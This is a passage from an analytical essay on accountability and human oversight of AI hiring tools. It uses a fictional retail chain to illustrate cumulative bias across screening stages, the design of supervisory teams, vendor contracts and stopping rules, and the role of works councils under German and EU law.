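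The chain could still end the harm without fixing the parser. Its staff could enter the missing jobs by hand, lower the cut-off or stop using the parser. Changing vendors can be expensive, as Sharma and Molamohammadi say, but that is a weak excuse for continuing to reject people on false records.

The combined result is accountability convolution, in which so many parties share the responsibility that none can see and control enough of the system to ensure that the whole is fair, yet each can show that it met its own obligations. The system still rejects qualified women with career breaks, even though the vendors tested their products, the HR department obtained a fairness summary, an auditor checked each component, and the recruiter reviewed the files she received.

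Rules that address only one party can have this effect. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit, but it puts no duties on vendors, which can cite trade secrets and decline to take part. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis that found missing demographic data and opaque methods among 116 filed audits.

Sharma and Molamohammadi based the four convolutions on earlier research and legal texts and didn't measure how often any of them occurs. The convolutions are more useful as questions for an employer to ask than as evidence that most hiring systems fail in these ways.

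Interviews with people in the industry suggest why companies may leave such questions unsettled. Elisabeth Kelan, a professor of leadership, interviewed 41 technology experts, HR professionals, AI companies and advisers, according to King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026). Many acknowledged that the tools could be biased but rarely saw this as a reason to reject them. They tended to treat discrimination as a legal, reputational or managerial risk that an organisation could control, for example with audits or human review. A company that adds a reviewer mainly to show that it manages risk has little reason to check whether she can catch errors, and she could easily become a moral crumple zone.

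The interviewees worked in the UK, elsewhere in Europe, the United States, Australia and the United Arab Emirates, and each interview lasted about an hour. Kelan examined how they talked about bias and responsibility. She did not test their tools or observe what happened after a complaint, so her study can't show how often companies blame reviewers unfairly.

### Three stages that each pass the four-fifths rule

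A calculation with invented figures shows how a disparity can arise without any single person being responsible for it. In this example, the chain recruits nationally and receives applications from 10,000 men and 10,000 women. It has added a minimum-experience filter, which uses the parsed CVs, and an automated interview from a third vendor.

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
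|---|---|---|---|
| Experience filter, using the parser's records | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Ranking model and the chain's cut-off | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 2,070 of 4,500 (46%) | 0.92 |
| Automated interview | 1,000 of 2,500 (40%) | 745 of 2,070 (36%) | 0.90 |

Every stage is comfortably above 0.8. Over the whole process, 10% of the men and 7.45% of the women succeed, and the ratio between those rates is the product of the three stages:

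0.90 × 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75

The process as a whole falls below the four-fifths threshold. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large with this many applicants (a two-proportion test gives a z-value of about 6.4).

One way to assign fault is to ask who could have prevented the result, and by that test every stage is at fault. If the experience filter had passed men and women at equal rates and nothing else had changed, the overall ratio would have been 0.92 × 0.90, or about 0.83. Equal rates in the interview would also have given 0.83, and equal rates in the ranking would have given 0.81.

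Asking who caused the result on their own gives the opposite answer. Only all three stages together take the ratio below 0.8, so each vendor can truthfully say that its product would have been acceptable in a different process.

Taking logarithms divides the disparity among the stages by turning the product into a sum, in which the filter and the interview each account for about 36% and the ranking for about 28%. These shares measure how much each stage contributed, but not blame. The interview might test a skill that the job requires, which may give the chain a good reason to keep it. The chain has no such reason to keep a filter that relies on missing work histories.

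The calculation also assumes that changing one stage doesn't affect the others. But a repaired parser would send a different group of women to the ranking model, and they might pass at a higher or lower rate than 46%. The chain would have to run the whole process again to find out.

Sharma and Molamohammadi note that regulations don't specify clearly whether an employer should apply the four-fifths rule at screening, at interview or to final hires. Someone who checks each stage separately would find nothing to investigate here. If three stages have equal ratios, each needs a ratio of about 0.93 for the overall ratio to reach 0.8, because 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 is about 0.80.

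The chain is the only party whose process covers all three stages. It can calculate the final ratio without seeing inside any vendor's product, as long as it knows how many men and women applied and how many of each succeeded. A job board that holds the applicants' data could make this difficult by refusing to share it. But if the chain has the totals and never calculates the ratio, it can't blame the vendors' secrecy for its failure to notice a disparity.

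### Whether one person can still be accountable

Managers often have to answer for work they did not do. A hospital director may have to explain a series of failed operations without being able to perform surgery. Similarly, the chain's HR director can explain why the chain bought the parser, which tests she asked for and what her staff did after the first complaints.

This exposes a weakness in the argument, because its first premise gives conditions for blame, and accountability and liability don't always depend on those conditions. Capasso and colleagues note that an organisation is liable for indirect discrimination under EU law even if it did not realise what was happening, although it can try to justify the practice objectively. If the premises are true, they show that no one person can supervise the whole system alone and that it would be unfair to blame one person for everything,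 but not that nobody can be accountable for it.

Ignorance is also a poor excuse when a person could have avoided it. If the HR director signed a contract that gave the chain no right to test the parser, and never asked for selection rates, she is partly to blame for her ignorance. This criticism applies more strongly to a national retailer than to a small shop that has to accept a vendor's standard terms. Sharma and Molamohammadi observe that customers depend heavily on large technology suppliers, which depend little on any one customer.

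Defenders of the argument can accept all this and ask what the HR director's accountability would achieve. If the parser's vendor won't disclose how its product handles career breaks, she can only repeat the vendor's fairness summary, and the board will learn nothing about the five missing years. Dismissing her might make her successor more careful about contracts, but it wouldn't fix the parser. The companies in the chain might also learn that they can survive a scandal by dismissing a manager, which would make the HR director the moral crumple zone instead of the recruiter.

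This reply is convincing about the limits of a single accountable manager. She can give a useful explanation only if the people who hold the facts are required to share them with her. Hughes et al. (2025) similarly connect knowledge with responsibility in their work on inequality in algorithmic hiring, calling for a "chain of knowledge" across disciplines as well as a "chain of responsibility" among the parties.

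The chain may still do better with an accountable manager. If nobody there has to account for the system as a whole, probably nobody will press the parser's vendor for an answer or add up the results of the three stages. Kelan's research suggests that, before adopting a tool, an employer should be clear about who is accountable, who can overrule the tool and how applicants can challenge a decision.

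The HR director can reasonably answer for the choice of products, the terms of the contracts and the time she gave the recruiter. The parser's developers are better placed to explain why they never tested it on CVs with long breaks. The recruiter can answer for the files she opened, if she had the time and information to judge them. None of this excuses the HR manager who ignored the earlier warning, since she could have paused the rejections without understanding the parser or the ranking model.

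## The case for a supervisory team and how it would work

At the retail chain, the recruiter can reverse a rejection, the vendors' engineers can change the software, and the HR director can cancel a contract. Each also learns things the others need to know. A supervisory team is a group of overseers with different roles, possibly from different organisations, who divide the oversight of one system. Supporters of such a team want the chain to give each part of the work to someone with the knowledge and power to do it, and to decide in advance how these people will alert one another.

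The main argument for a supervisory team is that no one person is in a position to see every error, and the person who notices one often can't stop it from happening again. A recruiter who finds ten damaged records can help those ten applicants, but the parser will keep damaging records unless she can reach someone with the power to repair or disconnect it.

Adding more recruiters would help much less. Suppose one recruiter catches half of the wrongful rejections she reviews. If a second recruiter is equally good and her mistakes are independent of the first's, together they catch 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. But if both see only the parsed record, neither can notice that the parser left out a job, so the second recruiter doesn't help those applicants. An analyst who compares pass rates works from different evidence, so she may notice the problem without opening any files.

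A single reviewer can ask an analyst or a lawyer for help, which works if she already suspects a problem. But if every file she opened looked normal, she would have no reason to ask about the totals, and an analyst with no duty to check them would probably have other work to do. A team needn't replace the named reviewer. She can be one of its members, and applicants still need someone to write to.

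*Boolean Clashes*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, supports monitoring more than the software. People and machines share the decisions in AI-driven recruiting, and discrimination can arise anywhere in that network, so checking only the AI system's outcomes will not remove it. At the chain, someone would also have to check how the HR managers wrote the job criteria and how the recruiter chose from the shortlist.

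### Who the proposals for recruitment would include

Several guides for employers recommend something close to a supervisory team, under other names. The World Economic Forum's *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence for Human Resources* advises employers to form an assessment team when they adopt an AI tool. The toolkit drew on more than 50 experts in HR, data science, employment law and ethics. The process it recommends also includes evaluating the tool's risks, introducing it and monitoring it.

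*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook that uses a recruitment tool as its worked example, assigns roles so that an employer can explain its decisions to applicants. Senior managers are responsible overall for making sure that the system is explainable, whether the organisation built it or bought it. An HR expert tells the data scientists how the organisation usually selects people and which qualities have mattered in the past. The workbook also calls for someone to maintain the system and see to improvements throughout its lifecycle.

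The team includes an HR expert because developers may not know what a good warehouse supervisor does. Her knowledge needs checking too. If the chain used to favour people with unbroken careers, she would pass that preference on to the developers even by describing its past hiring accurately.

Oversight also has to continue after the purchase. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* arranges its recommended checks by stage of procurement and deployment, but says employers should repeat many of them, including staff training, user feedback and model cards (short documents describing what a model is for and where it performs badly). If the assessment team disbanded once the chain had signed the contract, it would miss every later update.

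### Two layers and a cycle

Gaube and colleagues describe how the members of such a team could work together. Their framework covers any high-risk AI system, and they note that oversight may be shared among individuals, levels of management and organisations. Someone must then give each party explicit tasks. For instance, an operator might monitor single outputs, a specialist might review borderline cases, developers might study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer might check that the operators and developers are talking to each other.

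The framework has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the task and its risks, the AI system, any people who use the system, and the organisation's rules and constraints. At the retail chain, this layer includes the job of finding suitable supervisors, the parser and ranking model, the recruiter working through her shortlist, and the Friday deadline.

Like the hiring layer, the oversight layer has its own staff and rules, and often its own technology, such as a dashboard that warns when scores shift. Its task is to reduce the risks of the hiring work below it. Separating the two layers makes it easier to notice when the people involved have planned the hiring but not its oversight. For example, an employer may have a good ranking model and a skilled recruiter but have given no one time to check either.

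Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further, into at least three kinds of oversight:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when the recruiter stops a wrongful rejection.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many outputs, often over days or weeks. An analyst might find that women's scores have fallen and have the model retrained or the task reorganised.
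- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might require the chain to stop using a filter that she considers discriminatory.

Overseers in all three follow the same cycle. They monitor the task layer, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide whether to act, intervene if needed, and then monitor the effect. An intervention can also be a message to another part of the team. If the recruiter finds a parsing error, she can correct that applicant's record and ask the analyst to check how many other records have the same error.

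On this account, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding way to do this is handover, in which people take over when the system fails. Error detection requires people to recognise wrong outputs from a system that seems to be working. In synergy, people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, ideally well enough that people and system together outperform either alone. The chain could arrange handover by having its recruiters read CVs whenever the parser goes down, but this would not help applicants whose records the parser damages without anyone noticing.

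Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers evidence until she has enough to act. She will make some mistakes wherever she sets that point. She will stop a sound system more often if she acts on weak evidence, and leave a faulty one running longer if she waits for strong evidence.

They list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention. The table explains each one and adds an example of how it could fail at the retail chain.

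| Precondition | What it requires | How it could fail at the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The relevant evidence reaches the overseer in time | The recruiter's screen shows the parsed record without the original CV |
| Information detection | The overseer notices the evidence | The warning about missing jobs appears among dozens of minor ones |
| Information interpretation | The overseer judges correctly what the evidence means | The analyst puts a fall in women's scores down to a weaker group of applicants |
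| Oversight capability | The overseer has the authority, skills, willingness and awareness to act, and coordinates with the others | The analyst may stop the system but expects blame for delaying the vacancies |
| Intervention feasibility | An available action addresses the risk at an acceptable cost | The vendor has deleted the previous version, so the chain can't return to it |

A team makes several of these easier to meet, because each overseer needs only the information and skills for her own part. Punzi and colleagues ask in their checklist how much AI literacy overseers need, and in a team the answer can differ by role. The recruiter has to know how parsers fail, but she doesn't have to calculate an impact ratio. Coordination becomes harder, because an overseer may have to wait for a colleague to read her message.

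### Hiring manager, technician and compliance officer

In an appendix, Gaube and colleagues apply the framework to an automated video interview, which could be the one the chain bought from its third vendor. Applicants record answers to set questions. One module transcribes their speech, and another rates each person's fit from 0 to 100%. The rating module was trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and their answers. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially if the applicant's first language isn't English, and these errors can lower the rating.

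The hiring manager provides the real-time oversight. She has a tool that warns her about poor audio and a high word error rate, which is usually calculated as follows:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

If an applicant says 200 words and the transcript replaces 18, leaves out 9 and adds 3, the error rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Measuring this exactly requires a correct transcript to compare against, so the tool would have to estimate it during live interviews. The hiring manager also listens for accents and dialects that the software may handle badly. She decides whether the rating is good enough to use for this applicant. If it isn't, she can ignore it and assess the interview herself, and she reports the problem to the other overseers. The appendix does not list stopping the module among her powers.

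The hiring manager also uses the ratings to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview. Gaube and colleagues allow this because their framework describes roles, and one person can fill several. But her employer expects her to finish quickly, so although she has the best view of each applicant, she has a strong incentive not to look too closely. Gaube and colleagues also list limited time and large numbers of applicants as reasons real-time oversight may miss an inadequate rating.

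The technician oversees the system as a whole. Her dashboard compares the system's performance with set benchmarks, calculates several fairness metrics and warns her when a value is out of bounds. She also checks whether the ratings of different groups shift over time. She can alert the hiring manager and the compliance officers, and she can stop the evaluation module.

Compliance officers decide whether the problems that others report are fairness issues. They can also stop the module, and they suggest how to correct it. They depend heavily on those reports, so if the hiring manager treats every poor transcript as a one-off and the technician has no data on applicants' first languages, the compliance officers may have nothing to examine.

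Suppose a hiring manager at the chain receives a warning about an applicant with a strong Polish accent. She watches the recording, rates the answers herself and reports what she found. The technician checks the previous month, finds that the software rated 60 applicants on transcripts with similar error rates, and stops the module that afternoon. A compliance officer considers whether the ratings disadvantaged people of some national or ethnic origins, and tells the hiring manager which past interviews to assess again.

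The appendix doesn't specify who may restart the module or who contacts the vendor. It also sets no threshold at which someone must stop the module, and instead instructs the overseers to rely on their training, duties and discretion. Gaube and colleagues themselves identified a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two of the overseers.

Co-authors with expertise in the field wrote the hiring example as an exercise, and no employer tried it on real applicants. The example can help an employer find gaps in its plans, but it is not evidence that applicants would fare better. Researchers have studied a more traditional arrangement in practice. At Jobindex, a Danish job site, recruiters have final responsibility for which candidates the company contacts, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes how they take part from the analysis of the job advertisement onwards. Zhao and Wei cite a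 study of the Jobindex system that covered 17 months and 41,390 jobs. A study of a supervisory team on that scale would be much more informative than another template.

Small employers don't need a new employee for each role if they can't afford a technician and a compliance officer. A firm's only HR manager could check individual cases, while an outside adviser handled compliance for several firms. The vendor could supply the group totals, although it would then be reporting on its own product. Combining all the roles in one person saves money but brings back most of the problems of the single reviewer.

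The time a supervisory team takes is easier to justify as the number of applicants grows. A café with 50 applicants a year doesn't need a team, because it could read every CV in about four hours, at five minutes each. If the retail chain receives 1,000 applications a week, reading them all would take about 83 hours. Suppose a team needs 16 hours a week, with ten from a recruiter, four from an analyst and two from a compliance officer. This would take much less time, but the team would read only a sample of the CVs and could miss errors that follow no pattern.

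### Contracts, logs and stopping rules

A team inside the chain can stop a faulty product but needs the vendor's help to repair it. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that the contract specify who corrects bias in the training data and who corrects bias caused by the employer's settings. It should also set deadlines, divide the costs and describe how the companies will coordinate repairs that involve more than one of them. They also recommend terms that allocate liability for discrimination arising from the way the components interact, and terms that cover acquisitions in the middle of a contract, like the one in their fictional example.

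The logs matter as much as the contract, because without them the people in the chain could learn that a version of the system was faulty and still not know which applicants it had scored. For each screening decision, the employer and vendor should record which version was active. The employer should also log its settings, its cut-off and any manual overrides, and the vendor should log its updates and when it released them.

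Vendors may refuse to help because they consider their methods trade secrets, but the chain can do some testing without seeing the code. If its contract provides test access and keeps the old version available, it can run the same CVs through both versions and compare the scores to see whom a change affects. The comparison wouldn't explain why the scores changed, but the vendor could let an independent auditor investigate that by inspecting the model under a confidentiality agreement. A small firm that can't negotiate such terms may have to choose a more open vendor or do without the product.

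Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits at least every quarter, as well as after a vendor's update, a change to the cut-off or job requirements, or a large change in who applies. A system that treats groups acceptably at 1,000 applications a month may produce a disparity at 10,000 during a hiring surge, because different people are applying. They also want employers to prepare for failure by setting thresholds for suspending the system, naming who may change it, and planning how staff will screen applicants by hand while it is suspended.

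They don't say what the thresholds should be, and choosing one takes care. Suppose 38% of applicants with career gaps usually pass, and the chain decides to suspend automatic rejections if that rate falls by more than a quarter, to below 28.5%. If 150 such people apply each week, chance alone would push the rate below that line in less than one week in a hundred. With only 20 such applicants, chance would do so in about one week in six, and managers would soon ignore the alarm. A smaller employer could combine several months of data, but would then notice real problems later.

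The chain also has to write down who may do what. Zhao and Wei propose a deployment record for this, which covers every stage of the system's use. The retail chain might fill it in like this:

- Owner of the job requirements: the warehouse operations manager.
- Who can change a score or filter: the analyst, with the HR director's approval.
- Who approves actions that affect people outside the chain, such as rejection emails: the recruiter.
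- How applicants can contest the data: by writing to the recruiter, who must compare the parsed record with the original CV.
- What happens when sources disagree: the original CV counts until someone has asked the applicant.

They would add a system card that describes the whole product, because a card for the ranking model alone would leave out the parser and the cut-off. The system card would include the product's filters, model and prompt versions, known failures for particular groups, permissions, data retention and incident procedure.

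Zhao and Wei also propose that the software pass a case to a human reviewer when evidence is missing, sources conflict, uncertainty is high or the proposed action is irreversible. The reviewer would see the evidence for each job criterion and the exact action proposed, and she could ask for more information, overrule the system or stop the process. Even after she approved a recommendation, sending an email or changing a record would each need separate authorisation. She would record her reasons for any override, and the applicant could challenge the result.

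Sharma and Molamohammadi present their remedies as starting points that nobody has validated empirically, and Zhao and Wei acknowledge that their handover procedure is also unvalidated. Zhao and Wei suggest testing it against ordinary review, with the same fixed amount of staff time for each. Researchers would measure the quality of decisions and corrections, delays, automation bias, appeals, and how often the system passes cases from different groups to a person. An employer could use the same design to compare a team with a single reviewer. Both would need the same total staff time, because a team that spent 16 hours might do better than a reviewer who spent four simply by having more time.

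### Who does what at the retail chain

The table combines these proposals for the retail chain. The analyst fills the technician's role from the video interview example. Workers' representatives appear only where the chain must inform them, although they may have a claim to a larger role.

| Stage | Who watches | Who decides | Who can halt the system | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and training | Each vendor's developers, who test the product on varied CVs, including some with long career breaks | Each vendor's product manager | The vendor, by holding back the release | The chain, about test results and known weaknesses |
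| Purchase | The analyst and the compliance officer, who test the components together and read the contracts | The HR director | The compliance officer, by withholding her approval | Workers' representatives and both vendors |
| Configuration | The analyst, who runs test CVs through the whole system | The HR director, who approves the criteria and the cut-off | The analyst or the compliance officer, by delaying the launch | The recruiter and both vendors |
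| Use | The recruiter, who checks a sample of rejections, and the analyst, who checks the totals | The recruiter on individual applicants, and the HR director on the system | The analyst or the compliance officer; the recruiter can hold any rejection email | Applicants, about the system's part in the decision and how to contest it |
| Monitoring and updates | The vendors, the analyst and an outside auditor | The HR director, on advice from the analyst and the compliance officer | The analyst or the compliance officer | The recruiter, both vendors and any applicants who were wrongly rejected |
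| Retirement | The compliance officer, who checks what happens to the applicants' data | The HR director | The compliance officer, by blocking the deletion of records that a complaint depends on | The vendors and anyone with an open complaint |

The vendors have the largest role at the start, when the chain has the least influence. Yarrow interviewed 21 developers and vendors of hiring tools and, according to Zhao and Wei's summary, participants often described work on diversity and bias as something added later. The sample was mostly American and can't show how common this is, but the interviews still give the chain a reason to ask for the test results before it signs.

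A team could also decide slowly, because several busy people have to agree. Under the arrangement in the table, either the analyst or the compliance officer can stop the system alone, which reduces this problem. Restarting it takes longer, since the HR director decides and has to hear from both of them. This makes sense if a few days' delay in filling a vacancy does less harm than several hundred wrongful rejections. A hospital that urgently needs nurses might weigh the two differently.

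Not every case needs the same attention. Zhao and Wei cite the UK Department for Education's plan for checking job advertisements, which takes larger samples where the risk is higher and sends a case to a person if the automated check fails. The chain's recruiter could similarly read more of the rejections just below the cut-off and fewer of those at the bottom.

### A vendor update that lowers scores for career gaps

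Suppose the chain has replaced its faulty parser, so the ranking model now receives complete work histories. The chain gets 1,000 applications a week, half of them from women. On a Monday, the ranking vendor releases a new version, described in its release notes as better at recognising current skills. The chain's staff assume the change is minor and skip the test that should follow an update.

The recruiter checks 15 of each day's rejections before the system sends them in the evening. By Thursday afternoon she has seen 60 and found three people with solid experience and a long career break who scored just under 70. She reverses all three rejections. One would have looked like an ordinary borderline result, but three in a week seem odd to her, so she reports them to the analyst.

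The analyst doesn't know yet whether the software has changed or the recruiter has come across three unusual applicants. She puts the evening's rejections on hold anyway, which she can do without asking anyone. She sees in the log that a new version has been active since Monday. On Friday evening she runs the whole week's applications through the previous version, which the vendor had to keep available, and compares the results.

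| Group | Applicants | Pass with the previous version | Pass with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a career gap | 120 | 45 | 15 |
| Men with a career gap | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Women without a gap | 380 | 135 | 135 |
| Men without a gap | 470 | 188 | 188 |

She used the same CVs both times, so a change in who applied can't explain the difference. The pass rate for people with career gaps has fallen from 38% to about 13%, far below the chain's threshold for suspension. The impact ratio for women has also fallen, from 0.90 to 0.78, because 24% of the women had a career gap, compared with 6% of the men.

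She could calculate the ratio only because enough applicants had given their gender on a monitoring form. Without that information, the comparison would still have shown the effect on people with career gaps, because the dates of those gaps are in their CVs.

The compliance officer must now judge whether the chain may use the new version. She asks the vendor for evidence that recent, unbroken employment predicts how well someone will supervise a warehouse. The vendor replies that the weights in its model are a trade secret. She can conclude without the weights that the chain has no evidence to justify the disadvantage to women, so she advises the HR director to reject the update. The director returns to the previous version on Monday and formally notifies the vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem.

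Until then, the chain has to screen some applicants by hand. The analyst's comparison shows that the update changed results only for people with career gaps, about 30 of whom apply each day. The recruiter can read their CVs in two and a half hours, while the system continues to process the rest. If the team didn't know whom the fault affected, someone would have to read all 200 applications that arrive in a day, which would take almost 17 hours.

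Under the contract, the vendor must correct a fault in its model within an agreed time and pay for the chain's extra work. The vendor's engineers find that the new version gives too much weight to jobs held in the last three years. If the problem had come from the cut-off, the chain would have had to pay.

The team still has to deal with the applicants the system has already rejected. The new version rejected 38 applicants whom the old one would have passed. The recruiter had caught three of them, and the analyst's hold had stopped another 14 rejections before they went out. The remaining 21 applicants had already received rejection emails.

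Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that employers re-evaluate past candidates when they discover bias, and the version log makes it possible to find these 21. The recruiter writes to each of them to explain the system's error and invite them to continue their application. If a post has since been filled, the chain can offer an interview for the next vacancy, though that is much less useful to someone who needed the job that week.

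## What workers' representatives and ethics staff can contribute

In the retail chain's plan, workers' representatives learn about a new system when the chain buys it and take no further part. The case for a larger role is that they know the work and depend less on management than the recruiter or analyst does.

Suppose a warehouse supervisor sits on her company's works council, which staff elect to represent them. She can tell the HR director that someone who ran a night shift eight years ago can still run one, so the ranking model shouldn't count only recent experience. More generally, *People analytics in the workplace*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, argues that what an employer programmed a system to do matters more than how the mathematics works, and that employees understand the system's purpose better than computer scientists do. AlgorithmWatch therefore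 wrote a list of questions for works councils to put to management, ideally before the employer introduces a system. The argument is most convincing for job criteria, since knowing the job doesn't help anyone notice that women's scores have fallen. To notice that, a works council would need the group totals.

A recruiter may keep quiet about a problem because her manager judges her by how fast she fills posts. A works council member takes less of a risk by raising it. In Germany, an employer can't dismiss a council member with ordinary notice during her term or for a year afterwards, except in narrow cases such as the closure of the workplace. During her term, the employer can dismiss her for serious misconduct only if the council or a court agrees.

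### From a right to know to a right to refuse

Once the AI Act's duties for hiring systems apply, Article 26(7) will require employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Yusifli (2025), in *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, considers this an improvement on the 2021 draft, which contained no such duty. But Article 26(7) gives representatives no right to object. How they can use the information depends on national labour law and on how well organised the staff are, and Yusifli warns that workers often face a decision that has already been made.

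The article also fits recruitment badly because it covers workers who "will be subject to" the system, while most people the chain's ranking model scores are outside applicants. If the chain used the model only for outside applicants, it could argue that this article did not require it to inform its works council. That argument would be weaker if employees seeking promotion went through the same system. A separate paragraph, Article 26(11), requires the employer to inform the applicants themselves.

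Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring. That usually includes AI hiring systems, because their logs show how quickly each recruiter works and how often they overrule a score. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee with an impartial chair decides.

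The council has power here because it protects the recruiter's privacy, and using that power could make oversight harder. Logs of how fast a recruiter works can reveal automation bias, but a council might reasonably refuse to let managers see them. The chain could store the logs under pseudonyms and let the compliance officer identify a recruiter only when an applicant complains.

Section 95 bears more directly on the applicants' concerns. It requires employers to get the works council's consent for guidelines on selecting people to hire, and since 2021 the Act has explicitly included guidelines drawn up with AI. The chain's minimum-experience filter and its cut-off of 70 would plausibly count as guidelines, so the council could refuse consent to both. In workplaces with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand that the employer adopt guidelines.

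The council may need technical help to use these powers well. Normally it has to show that it needs an outside expert, but under section 80 it doesn't have to show this when it must assess AI. The employer pays, but the council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the cost.

Finally, section 99 requires an employer with more than 20 employees entitled to vote to obtain the council's consent to each hire and show it the applications. In a dispute that reached Germany's Federal Labour Court in December 2023, an employer had given council members laptops on which they could view applicants' documents in its recruitment software. The council argued that this wasn't enough and refused its consent to a hire. The court sided with the employer because members could look at the documents whenever they wished during the procedure and take notes.

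The dispute concerned ordinary software for managing applications, so the court didn't have to decide whether a council may see an AI system's score. German courts have held that the documents an employer must show include its own test results, and a score is plausibly similar. For the applicant with the career break, the parsed record would matter more than the score, but a council member would find the error only if she had time to look through the rejected applications as well as the successful one.

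### The Platform Work Directive as a model

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets stronger oversight rules for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing an automated system or substantially changing one, as Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) explains. Workers can also ask for a person to review significant decisions.

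Article 10 of the directive adds duties that the AI Act lacks. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps such as changing the system or ending its use. The platform must also give its overseers the authority to override decisions, and may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority.

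This last rule would help the chain's recruiter, but an evaluation every two years suits hiring less well. The update that lowered scores for career gaps caused the system to wrongly reject 38 people within a week, long before such an evaluation would have found the problem. Consultation on substantial changes wouldn't necessarily have caught it either, because the chain's staff thought the update was minor.

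Nobody can yet judge how well the directive works. The deadline for EU countries to write it into national law arrived on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. Human Rights Watch reported that by late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight countries had not published a draft.

### EU plans for other workplaces

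The directive covers only platform work, and EU institutions have spent the past year arguing about whether other employers should face similar rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct, monitor or evaluate staff. In November 2025, the European Parliament's employment committee called for a law that would prevent employers from letting an algorithm alone decide whether to hire or fire someone, according to the Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*. Employers' groups objected in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025), arguing that the AI Act, the GDPR and labour law already provided a comprehensive framework.

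The full European Parliament adopted a resolution on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions (official record of *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). Accounts differ on how much it asked for. *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that members had removed a call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's own research service, describes the resolution as a call for a directive. The adopted text asks the European Commission for "a proposal", which can be read either way.

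The European Parliament recommended that job applicants be told about automated decision-making systems when they apply. It also recommended requiring employers to consult workers' representatives about systems that directly affect workers' pay, evaluation, working arrangements, tasks or hours, but it didn't include recruitment in that list. A works council could therefore have a clear right to be consulted about shift-scheduling software but a doubtful one for hiring software.

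The Commission answered on 10 March 2026 without promising legislation, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. But it then held a consultation from 20 July to 28 September on a planned Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management as one of five subjects (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wanted binding law and complained that the Commission often listed non-legislative measures as options. *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, by the law firm DLA Piper, noted that the Commission hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments.

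Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) report in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that, at the end of November, Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible Commission vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, and each country would need time to apply it. The AI Act's duties for hiring systems, due in December 2027, will probably take effect first.

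The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want workers to bargain over the introduction and design of these systems. They argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before their employer installs it. In a survey cited by the European Parliament, fewer than half of employed people said their employer had even told them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation.

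Aloisi and De Stefano argue that participation needn't be costly, citing an OECD experiment in three German firms where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of jobs. This is encouraging, but it concerns people who already had jobs, so an employer can't infer from it whether consultation would make its hiring fairer.

### Where representatives could act

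To bargain over a system's design, representatives need to know when the important choices are made. Hondrich and Mollen divide the development of a system into five stages in their chapter *Implementing employee interest along the Machine Learning Pipeline*, published by the European Trade Union Institute. The table summarises what they think representatives could do at each stage and adds an example from the retail chain.

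| Stage | What representatives could do | Example at the retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Question the system's purpose and how much it decides without a person | Insist that the model may rank applicants but not reject them |
| Data | Ask where the data came from and explain its context | Point out that few past supervisors had career breaks because the chain rarely hired such people |
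| Model training | Press for safeguards against bias and for a model that people can understand | Ask for tests on CVs with long breaks |
| Deployment | Watch how the system performs on real cases and how staff use its output | Ask recruiters whether they still open files that scored below 70 |
| Retraining | Check whether the system is learning from its own earlier decisions | Object to training data that contains only people whom the old model passed |

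The risk in the last row can grow even if nobody changes the model's design. If the ranking model passes few people with career breaks, few of them become supervisors, and the next set of training data contains hardly any who succeeded. The retrained model may then score such people even lower. Works council members who remember good supervisors with career breaks can challenge the low scores, but the vendor would still need data on similar people to correct the model.

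Hondrich and Mollen describe an ideal scenario and expect representatives to need outside machine-learning experts. With hiring software, the vendor has normally chosen the data and trained the model before the chain hears of the product, so the chain's works council is too late to take part in the second and third stages. It can still refuse to agree to the purchase until the vendor provides test results. A vendor with hundreds of customers is unlikely to redesign its product for one works council, but it might negotiate with a union that represents staff at many of those customers.

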